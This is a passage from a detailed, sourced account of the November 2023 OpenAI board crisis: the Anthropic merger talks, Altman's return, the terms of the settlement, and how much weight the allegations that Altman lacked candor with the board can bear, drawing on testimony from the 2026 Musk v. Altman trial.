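The directors also met the executive team. Sutskever's deposition doesn't date the meeting, but in it he recalled the executives saying that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her reply makes sense under OpenAI's Charter, which put humanity ahead of the company, and because a board that will accept anything to save the company can't stand up to someone able to wreck it. But the directors needed these executives to keep the business running, and Toner had in effect told them that their jobs were expendable. Sutskever testified that his own answer at that point was "definitely 'No'". So the four directors who had agreed to dismiss Altman differed on how much harm to OpenAI the dismissal could justify.

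### The approach to Anthropic

That weekend, probably on Saturday, the board also discussed merging with Anthropic, a competitor run by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had both left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020. According to Sutskever, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership under the proposal. Drew pointed out in The Information that this could have made Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI.

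Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, but he did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or the reverse. The board then spoke to both Amodeis, who were excited but raised practical difficulties. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He said the talks ended almost at once because of obstacles that Anthropic raised, though he didn't know what they were. News reports in 2023 said only that Dario Amodei turned the board down.

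After the transcript came out, Toner disputed Sutskever's account of the call, though not that it took place. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, she said that she had not made the call happen and that Sutskever was wrong to remember the other directors as supportive. Sutskever testified under oath, but he was recalling a brief conversation from two years earlier and admitted to gaps in his memory. Toner, who was also on the call, was not under oath when she responded.

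The Marketing AI Institute thought the obstacles to a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic probably involved the companies' agreements with investors. This is plausible, because an internal OpenAI memo from 2019, described by GeekWire, gave Microsoft approval rights over any merger. Anthropic's investors included Google and Amazon, Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing.

A takeover by Anthropic could have given the board an experienced chief executive and management team when its own interim chief was working against it. But OpenAI's staff would have had to accept new leaders who had left to compete with them, only a day or two after losing Altman.

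### Sunday: a third chief executive

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati, Lightcap and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, pressed for a new board. Murati also tried to rehire Altman. As interim chief executive, she might have been able to hire staff, but only the board could give him his old job back. Field reports that when Altman texted Murati to ask whether D'Angelo knew about this, she said yes.

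Meanwhile, the directors were looking for her replacement. They reportedly offered the job to Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software-hosting company GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Both declined, and the directors then hired Emmett Shear, co-founder and former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

Altman learned of this from Murati. When he asked her whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." She wrote that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night, a "rando twitch guy". Field puts these messages at around 2:30 on Monday morning, but Shear had the job by Sunday, so that time is probably not Pacific.

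Murati also wrote that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". So they were able to explain themselves at some length, but they did so when they were about to replace her as head of the company. She texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the board's Sunday statement.

The board replaced Murati, the interim chief executive, who was trying to reverse its decision, with Shear, an outsider who had no following at OpenAI. Many employees took the appointment as proof that the board wouldn't compromise, and dozens announced that they were resigning. Even Shear, the board's own choice, promised an investigation into Altman's removal. Late that night, Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would have jobs at Microsoft.

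### Monday and Tuesday: the board gives way

On Monday morning, Altman was still trying to return to OpenAI, with a job at Microsoft as his alternative, although Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that he and Brockman "now work for Microsoft". Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed and publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal. Scott replied "For real this time?" when Murati texted him early that morning that they were "close to having the board resign".

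Losing Sutskever's support barely reduced the board's formal authority. After Friday the board had four members, so if the 2016 rules still applied, electing or removing a director took three votes. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had those three votes, so nobody could force them out. They could also have removed Sutskever, but they could not make anyone work for the chief executive they had chosen.

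Murati had told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply didn't want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). She was hardly neutral by then, but her description fits Toner's reported answer to the executives. If her description was accurate, the threat to destroy OpenAI should not have moved the directors. But Microsoft's offer meant that Altman and most of the staff could carry on the same work at a company where OpenAI's nonprofit board had no say, so if the directors had held out, they would have lost OpenAI without stopping him.

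The remaining directors could still bargain because Altman could not lawfully return, and new directors could not take their seats, unless the board agreed. On Tuesday, Shear talked to the remaining directors while Altman consulted Microsoft's executives about who should join the board. In the morning Altman had "a positive update, ish", GeekWire reports, and by evening he had proposed the arrangement that the board accepted. OpenAI announced the agreement late that night, when it was already Wednesday, November 22, on the East Coast.

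### The terms of the settlement

The terms gave Altman less than he had asked for. The New Yorker later reported that he had repeatedly insisted that every director who had backed his removal resign. Bloomberg News reported during the talks that the board would also have to clear him of wrongdoing.

| Issue | What Altman's side sought | What the two sides agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Altman's return | Altman returned and Shear left |
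| The four directors who dismissed him | Resignation of all four | McCauley, Sutskever and Toner left; D'Angelo stayed |
| New directors | A new board | Bret Taylor as chairman, and Larry Summers |
| The seats lost on Friday | Probably a seat for Altman | Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat |
| Altman's conduct | A statement clearing him | An internal investigation |

Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Summers, a former US treasury secretary, formed a three-member interim board with D'Angelo. Earlier on Tuesday the parties had been discussing five members, and Nadella had asked Altman whether the plan was still Summers, another person "and you three", which suggests that Altman was going to be one of the five. He gave up that seat to get his job back. Brockman also returned to the company, but he no longer chaired the board or had a vote on it.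 Sutskever lost his board seat but remained an employee until May 2024.

D'Angelo was the only director to serve on both the old board and the new one. He knew why the four had acted, and keeping him meant that not everyone on the new board had joined as part of the deal for Altman's return. He was also the director who had reportedly looked for a compromise during the weekend, which made him easier for Altman's side to accept than McCauley or Toner.

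The investigation let both sides put off the question of whether Altman had done anything wrong, which they couldn't settle, so the departing directors did not have to clear him and he did not have to admit anything. The day after the deal, Meyer (2023) noted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Altman was back in charge but facing an inquiry into his conduct. Altman had proposed that Taylor handle the inquiry.

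The three-member board was a risk for Altman because D'Angelo, who had already voted to dismiss him, needed only one of the two newcomers' votes to do it again. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, considered Summers smart but "mercurial" and warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry." Altman told the Microsoft executives that he would accept Summers anyway, writing, "it's bullshit but i want to save this."

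## Lack of candor as a ground for dismissal

OpenAI's directors gave one reason for dismissing Altman, which was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Candor toward a board means telling it fully and truthfully what it needs to know to oversee the company. A chief executive can fail to be candid by lying to the directors, but also by leaving out something important or letting them go on believing something untrue.

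A chief executive who changes priorities every week may be a bad manager, but he isn't deceiving the board unless he misleads the directors about it. Much of the evidence against Altman concerns his dealings with his executives, so it supports the board's stated reason for dismissing him only indirectly, as a sign of whether the directors could rely on his word.

A chief executive's lack of candor can justify dismissal even if no single instance is serious, because part-time directors can't check most of what they hear. Suppose they rely on 100 statements from the chief executive and can check ten. If two of the ten are wrong, and the ten were typical, then about 18 of the other 90 are wrong too, but the directors don't know which. Even if the two errors are trivial, the board can no longer rely on the other 90 statements. OpenAI's directors made this argument in a statement during the crisis,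 quoted by Field, which said that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

Toner gave a fuller account on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said all four directors who voted for the dismissal had concluded that they couldn't believe what Altman told them. According to Fortune (2024), she added that the board took so long to act because he had a convenient excuse for each incident. Innocent explanations that are plausible individually can become implausible together as the incidents add up. If each incident is twice as likely with a deceptive chief executive as with a careless one, five independent incidents multiply the odds of deception by 2⁵, or 32. But this calculation holds only if the incidents are independent, and the directors learned of many of those in Altman's case through the same person.

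### What the board heard, and what it didn't

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board first. Toner said on the podcast that the directors learned about it on Twitter, and she repeated this under oath in May 2026. She testified that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis has four children with Musk, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but OpenAI has not claimed that the board knew.

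The new directors Taylor and Summers responded in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable defense of Altman's motives, since few people foresaw how popular ChatGPT would become. It is a less convincing defense of not telling the board, because a free chatbot reaches a much wider public than a model sold to programmers, and the board's role was to oversee such decisions. Still, this was only an omission, almost a year old when the board acted, and it would hardly have justified a dismissal by itself.

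The OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies, legally belonged to Altman. According to Toner, he didn't tell the board this, though he was presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman gave up control of the fund in April 2024. OpenAI said that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to set it up, and that the arrangement was temporary and gave him no financial interest in the fund. If this is right, he had nothing to gain personally from the fund's profits. But he legally controlled a fund that carried the company's name, and directors need to know such things to watch for conflicts of interest.

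At the 2026 trial, Altman confirmed that he also held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, which he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo challenged him for telling a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning that interest, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Asked about OpenAI's dealings with companies he had invested in, Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate. An incomplete answer to senators doesn't prove that he kept anything from the board. The board's minutes might show what he told the directors.

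Toner's most serious accusation was that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. The New Yorker described one such occasion in an investigation published in April 2026. In late 2022, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, which cites a thread by Ronan Farrow, who co-wrote the investigation. Altman disputed or did not recall several of the events in the investigation.

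If the account is accurate, Altman told the directors something false about a matter they were responsible for overseeing. He may have believed it, since a busy chief executive who hears that some features have passed a review might carelessly say that they all have. Either way, the directors would have been misinformed, and Toner found out only because she asked for the paperwork.

Murati described a similar episode involving GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that when a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that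 Murati had checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice. Altman said this to an executive, not to the directors, but it concerned the same safety process the directors were struggling to get reliable information about.

### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner published a paper with two colleagues that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's caution. Altman wanted her off the board, and he was entitled to argue for that. Sutskever, who at one point had backed her removal, testified in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper.

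Toner said that Altman lied to other directors to push her out. The New Yorker reported in December 2023 that Altman had approached directors individually, and that when they compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that he admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board.

The directors could check this allegation by asking one another what they had said. If Altman did invent a director's opinion, he also lied to the board about one of its own members, and the subject involved no technical detail that could be misunderstood. But by Toner's account, the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal when this happened, so it can only have reinforced doubts they already had.

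### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever wrote two memos in the fall of 2023, one about Altman and one about Brockman. Published figures for their length differ because they refer to different documents:

- The memo about Altman, Exhibit 19 in Sutskever's deposition, has 52 pages.
- The New Yorker's figure of roughly 70 pages covers memos about both men. If there were only these two, the one about Brockman has about 18 pages.
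- Farrow's figure of more than 200 pages refers to documents related to an unnamed "close colleague" of Altman. This is probably Dario Amodei, since Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) lists him with Sutskever among the people who compiled memos.

After Sutskever told the three outside directors what he thought of Altman, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together the memo in response and sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he gathered evidence for about a year, but in the deposition he said only that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least that long.

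On the first page of the document, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. The document also contained screenshots and short accounts of particular disputes, some of them years old. One concerned Dario Amodei, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands, which he thought Altman should have rejected outright. Another concerned Altman's treatment of Murati and Daniela Amodei. In a section on "subtle retaliation", Sutskever described what he thought Altman had done after Murati criticized him.

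Sutskever had witnessed one of the disputes himself. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, then the director of research, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he regarded this as lying. That is a stronger accusation than the one about Amodei's demands, because putting off a decision may only be weak management, while promising incompatible things to two people misleads at least one of them.

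Sutskever relied on Murati for most of the rest. He did not ask Jason Kwon, whose opinion was at issue in the GPT-4 Turbo episode, and he testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety review or whether Altman had opposed it. He also did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Altman and Murati that he described. In the memo he suggested that the directors talk to several other employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he didn't know whether they did. He said in 2025 that he still considered secondhand knowledge useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation".

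The 52 pages contain far fewer independent pieces of evidence than their length suggests. They show a pattern if Murati was accurate, but if she misunderstood Altman or resented him, the same mistake could run through many of the examples. The directors had also asked for supporting screenshots, not for evidence that might clear Altman. A critic with access to years of messages could probably find some embarrassing ones from almost any executive.

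### Friction, chaos and "psychological abuse"

Murati had already written a list of complaints on September 30, 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, and apparently shared it with Altman. She complained of "constant panic" and of pressure to keep changing priorities and moving people around, Field reports. She also asked Altman to bring his concerns directly to her so that she would not hear about them from others. The date makes it implausible that she invented these problems to justify removing him. But they are ordinary management complaints, and none of them concerns what he told the board.

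In 2026 she went further, testifying under oath that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", that he pitted executives against one another and undermined her in her job, and that he was at times deceptive, Khaleej Times reported. She has co-founded a competing AI company, which gives her a commercial reason to criticize him, but the 2022 document shows that some of her criticism predates the company.

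The harshest phrase, "psychological abuse", comes from Toner's podcast interview. According to Gizmodo, she said two executives used it to describe Altman's behavior when they came to the board with screenshots in October 2023. She said they also told the directors they couldn't trust Altman and did not believe he would change. Toner didn't name the executives, but the description fits Sutskever and Murati. Murati described her own concerns much more mildly under oath. The phrase may well accurately report how someone felt in a private conversation, but it isn't independent evidence of what Altman did.

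Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" and consistently collegial with his managers. They could judge only his behavior after his return, when he knew that the new board had reason to watch him closely. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), Taylor also pointed out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. Their support is relevant to a claim that he mistreated people throughout the company, but most employees had no way of knowing what he told the directors.

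### Loopt and Y Combinator

Critics also point to Altman's earlier career. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that senior employees at Loopt, his first startup, had twice urged its board to fire him for deceptive and chaotic behavior. Loopt's directors kept him until the company was sold. In his memo, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He got this from Murati, who got it from Brad Lightcap, and he didn't check it with Lightcap.

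Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, denied in 2024 that the company had fired Altman. He said its leaders had asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay. Graham, unlike Sutskever, was there, so his account deserves more weight, though he is a longtime supporter of Altman.

### The testimony of May 2026

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman made these accusations under oath, defending their own decision. Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). In recorded testimony shown the next day, McCauley said that Altman's deceptions had fostered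 a "toxic culture of lying", according to *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026).

Sutskever's testimony is harder to attribute to self-interest. He estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), so he stood to lose a great deal by damaging the company. He confirmed what he had written about Altman and didn't withdraw the accusation. He explained that he had backed Altman's return to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

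Altman took the stand on May 12. Molo named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley and asked whether he agreed with their assessments. Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree. He described the events as "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," Wang reported. He would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Hairsine (2026) reported in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* that when Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered, "I do not think so."

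This denial of lying could be true of every incident, but it doesn't fully answer the charge of a lack of candor, which depends on what the directors knew rather than what Altman intended. A chief executive who repeatedly gives the board a false picture, even through haste or optimism, prevents it from doing its job. But intention matters for the remedy. If the problem was carelessness, the board could have demanded written reports and direct access to other executives. Those measures would work less well against someone determined to deceive it.

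The table sorts the allegations by the strength of the evidence for each.

| Evidence | Allegation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Documented or admitted | Altman legally controlled the startup fund | OpenAI's own explanation |
| Documented or admitted | He had an indirect interest in OpenAI | His testimony |
| Several witnesses | The board had no notice of ChatGPT's release | Toner and Zilis |
| Several witnesses | He set executives against one another | Sutskever and Murati |
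| Several witnesses | He misrepresented directors' views about removing Toner | Toner, and unnamed people who spoke to The New Yorker |
| Mainly one person | He hid his control of the fund from the board | Toner |
| Mainly one person | He wrongly told the board that a panel had approved safety features | Toner, citing documentation |
| Mainly one person | He falsely said that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review | Murati |
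| Mainly one person | Executives suffered "psychological abuse" | Toner, quoting two executives |
| Mainly one person | Y Combinator pushed him out for similar behavior | Murati, quoting Lightcap |

The case that Altman left the board uninformed is fairly strong, but the case that he knowingly lied to it is weaker because it depends heavily on Toner's account of the safety approvals and on private conversations about her removal. Comparing the safety panel's records from late 2022 with the minutes of the board meeting where Altman described the panel's decisions could show whether what he said was false, but not whether he knew it was false.

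## Why the board acted: competing explanations and the later record

A board's stated reason for dismissing someone may differ from its members' motives for voting to do so. The stated reason has to be acceptable to lawyers, staff and investors, and to everyone who signs it. D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner could all agree that Altman had not been "consistently candid", but each of them may have had other motives. Dismissing him took all four votes, so an explanation that accounts for only three members' votes is incomplete.

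### How the record grew

The first explanations came from anonymous sources while the two sides were still negotiating. On the weekend after the dismissal, Bloomberg reported that Altman had clashed with the board, particularly Sutskever, over how fast to develop and sell AI. Leaks like this are fairly reliable about dates and meetings but unreliable about motives. Each side wanted employees and investors to believe its version, and readers couldn't tell which side the leaks came from.

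Toner gave the first detailed account under her own name, in interviews in 2024. She was defending a decision that had cost her a board seat, and nobody cross-examined her. She told much the same story under oath two years later, as Robertson and Lopatto noted in their trial coverage. Her testimony makes it likely that she believes her account, but doesn't independently confirm it.

Two books followed in May 2025, *The Optimist* by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey and *Empire of AI* by the journalist Karen Hao. Both relied heavily on insiders, many of them unnamed. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains a small test of Hagey's reporting. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy read Sutskever two sentences from an article by Hagey about the dismissal. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the board to change so that Altman could be replaced, but denied the article's claim that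 he had expected employees to cheer. He also said he had never spoken to Hagey about the article. Her sources were describing someone else's thoughts, so the error is not surprising.

The deposition, from October 2025, is better evidence because lawyers for both sides questioned Sutskever under oath. Musk's lawyer wanted Altman to look dishonest, and Eddy wanted Sutskever's memo to look like gossip. Sutskever had some reason to help OpenAI, since he still had a financial interest in it and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, but he stood by the memo. His memory was poor, though, and he couldn't say for certain which director had asked him for the memo, or when. He had also written it before he knew how the dismissal would turn out, so it is a better guide than his testimony to what he thought in 2023.

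Sutskever was testifying in a lawsuit that Musk had filed in 2024. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman, Brockman and the company of turning a charity into a business for their profit, with Microsoft's help. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had failed to get control of OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and was now trying to hurt a competitor. Musk wanted up to $150 billion for the nonprofit and the removal of Altman and Brockman. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member jury decided in less than two hours that he had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyers promised to appeal. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit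 against OpenAI*, reported that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult because whether Musk had met the three-year deadline was a question of fact.

The court in *Musk v. Altman* did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and nobody had asked it to rule on whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. Musk's lawyers brought up the dismissal to attack Altman's honesty. The judge had said that the case depended on whom the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). But the jurors decided it on a filing deadline, so they did not have to settle that question.

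The lawsuit put most of the main participants under oath. In January 2026, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Murati, Toner and McCauley. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes extracts. The witnesses risked perjury charges if they lied, but they had two years before testifying to settle on a version of events.

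Three weeks before the trial, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their investigation in The New Yorker. They had talked to more than 100 people and obtained the memos about Altman. In the WNYC Studios interview *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found no smoking gun, only an accumulation of small incidents. Farrow added that Altman's rivals, including intermediaries, some of whom Musk had paid, were spreading damaging claims about Altman's private life. Many people in the industry repeated the worst of these as common knowledge, but the reporters found no evidence for it. The accusations of dishonesty should be treated with the same caution, because a few firsthand accounts are much better evidence than a hundred people repeating a claim.

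### Safety and the speed of release

A dispute over safety explains Altman's dismissal only if the directors dismissed him because they thought that OpenAI was taking dangerous risks and that he was the obstacle to reducing them.

There is decent evidence that some directors saw Altman as an obstacle. Heath reports that in 2023 the directors considered several AI safety experts for the board, including Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with a commercial startup background, which helped deadlock the board. Sutskever had broader doubts about Altman. Fortune (2025), citing Hao, quoted Sutskever as saying that Altman was not the person who should have "the finger on the button for AGI".

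Most of the evidence suggests that the directors didn't dismiss Altman over a particular safety dispute. Emmett Shear, the chief executive they hired on the Sunday, wrote that night that he had checked their reasoning before taking the job. He said the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Shear had heard this from the directors, but he was also trying to calm a staff in revolt. The law firm that later investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new board also concluded that neither product safety nor the pace of development had caused it.

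The directors' choice of successors also suggests that safety wasn't their main concern. They first picked Murati, who had led development of the products that a board worried about speed would want to hold back. They then picked Shear, who had argued publicly for slowing AI down but said he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models. Only their approach to Anthropic suggests otherwise, and they made it when their original plan was already failing.

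It would also be odd for the directors to hide a safety motive. They could have cited OpenAI's Charter to justify acting on one, and it would have sounded better than a complaint about how Altman communicated with them. They may have feared alarming customers or regulators in November 2023. But Toner and McCauley have since had many chances to say that they fired Altman over a dangerous model, and they have talked mainly about his honesty instead.

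A more dramatic version of the safety explanation appeared on November 22, 2023, when Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The report connected the letter with Q* (pronounced "Q star"), a system that could solve certain math problems, though only at a grade-school level. Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources described it as one of several factors behind the dismissal. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

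Q* probably had little or nothing to do with the dismissal. For it to have been the cause, the letter must have existed, reached the directors before they signed on November 16 and changed at least one vote. The research was real. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak", and OpenAI reportedly developed the work into the reasoning models that it began to release in September 2024. But nobody has produced the letter, and the directors' published testimony attributes the decision to other things. As chief scientist, Sutskever had little need for a letter to learn about OpenAI's research, and he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

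### Distrust of Altman

The second explanation is that the directors could no longer trust what Altman told them. This is close to the official reason, and three of the four directors have supported it under oath. D'Angelo has said far less in public, but he pressed Altman on who owned the startup fund.

The board members' testimony is self-serving, since a board that dismisses someone for dishonesty will naturally keep calling him dishonest. McCauley's deposition is helpful because it covers specific incidents. According to Heath, she agreed that six of them contributed to the decision to dismiss Altman. Each concerned his candor, OpenAI's safety oversight, or both.

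| What McCauley said contributed | Candor? | Safety oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's delays over adding a safety expert to the board | No | Yes |
| His statement that a safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
| His failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India without a safety review | Yes | Yes |
| His failure to tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Yes | Partly |
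| His claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board | Yes | No |
| His claim that lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Yes | Yes |

Five of the six incidents concern candor, and at least four concern safety. The only one not about candor is the quarrel over the safety expert, and few boards would dismiss a successful chief executive over that. The two not clearly about safety are the release of ChatGPT, a year earlier, and a misquotation. Neither distrust nor safety alone makes a convincing case for the dismissal. However, the lawyer named the incidents and McCauley agreed to each, so the list doesn't show which mattered most to her or what she would have said unprompted.

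The overlap supports the argument that distrust was a safety concern. The directors believed they had a duty to stop OpenAI from releasing something dangerous, but they relied largely on Altman to tell them which safeguards it had followed. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Toner learned that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved only one of the three additions to GPT-4. If Altman's word was unreliable, the board could not do its job, even if he cared about safety and agreed with the directors on every release. This is compatible with Shear's statement, because the directors didn't need a specific disagreement about safety to conclude that they couldn't supervise it.

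One objection is that the directors could have told the safety committee to report to them directly. That would have helped with the approvals, but the directors would have asked about a test in India only if they already suspected one. Regular reports from the committee might have covered the test too, but only if the committee had been told about it, and Microsoft, which ran the test, apparently didn't tell it.

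Another objection is that the argument depends on how dangerous the technology is. To someone who sees GPT-4 Turbo as ordinary software, a skipped review is a procedural lapse. Farrow told WNYC Studios that in 2023 people in the industry had not yet agreed on whether the leaders of AI companies should meet a higher standard of integrity than other executives. The directors evidently thought so. Sutskever seems to have become less hopeful about finding such leaders. In 2025 he testified that the people who end up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at wielding power, and that choosing among them will be "like choosing between different politicians".

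The directors had known about some of the incidents for months before November 2023, so distrust doesn't explain why they acted then. Departures from the board that year can explain the timing without any new discovery or deception. Toner testified that the starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide in her, Ortutay and O'Brien report. Sutskever had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures gave him his chance. Altman had caused some of them. He had reportedly asked Hoffman to leave, and a text from Zilis to a friend, later a trial exhibit, suggests that he also told her to go because Musk's plans for a rival AI company had become widely known. If both had stayed, the board would have had eight members in November and the four would have been one vote short.

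### A struggle among executives

The third explanation is that ambitious or aggrieved executives used the board to remove Altman. This is right only if the executives supplied the case against him and expected to gain from his removal, and the outside directors acted because of them.

The executives did supply much of the case against Altman. Sutskever wrote the memos, mostly with Murati's screenshots, and Murati got the top job. Sutskever also had a grievance. In December 2023, The New York Times reported that Altman had promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level and that Sutskever had told directors he might quit, which they took as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. Sutskever's lawyer said it was "categorically false" that he had threatened to leave.

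It's less clear that Sutskever or Murati expected to gain. Heath found a text from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, which implies that Sutskever had about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about losing them, but an ambitious man would normally hesitate to risk that much in a fight over rank. Murati spent her weekend as interim chief executive trying to bring Altman back, which would be strange if she had schemed to replace him, though she may have changed her mind when she saw how the staff reacted.

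The outside directors, however, had their own dispute with Altman over who would sit on the board. In April 2023, Altman told them by email that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had become too large and that D'Angelo should probably step down. Toner testified that this surprised her, because the directors had agreed that only close involvement with a company training competing frontier models would disqualify a director. D'Angelo's product, Poe, only used other companies' models. When she objected, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was confusing people inside OpenAI. She persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first, and later learned that Altman had complained to him only about Poe's use of Anthropic's models. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to take oversight seriously.

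She also testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's presidential campaign and expected Hurd to return to the board afterward. He dropped the idea when she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. A director who had accepted such a gift would have found it awkward to vote against the donor.

If Toner's account is right, Altman had tried to push out two of the three outside directors by November, and they had good reason to fear for their seats. But no one has reported a similar threat to McCauley, who voted the same way. Toner and D'Angelo may also have wanted to stay because they thought an independent board was the only check on Altman, not because they cared about the seats themselves. Self-preservation probably made the dismissal more urgent for them, but distrust of Altman is the only motive that at least three of the four directors demonstrably shared.

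### Where the accounts still conflict

- **Who started it.** Toner named Sutskever. He testified that he thought termination was appropriate but wrote the memo because the directors asked for it. By some accounts that Field mentions, Murati more or less began the internal conversation. All three versions could be true, with Murati complaining to Sutskever, Sutskever going to Toner and the directors asking him for proof. But Toner also testified that the two executives' concerns had advanced the board's own, so the directors had some doubts before Sutskever approached them. How close they were to acting without him is unclear.
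- **What Murati wanted.** Hao reported that Murati told staff in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI. Under oath, Murati described her concerns as purely about management. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her, Republic World reported. He also thought it likely that she saw his finished memo, though he had no definite memory of it. If she did, she must have known that her screenshots could help to end Altman's career. She could still have expected a warning or an investigation rather than an immediate dismissal.
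- **Whether Altman had a financial stake in the startup fund.** Toner testified that the directors learned he did, which OpenAI denies. The fund's legal agreements should settle this.
- **What the directors thought of merging with Anthropic.** Sutskever and Toner still disagree about this. The answer affects the safety explanation, because directors who were eager to hand OpenAI to a more cautious rival probably cared about more than Altman's honesty.

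## The staff letter as a threat to leave

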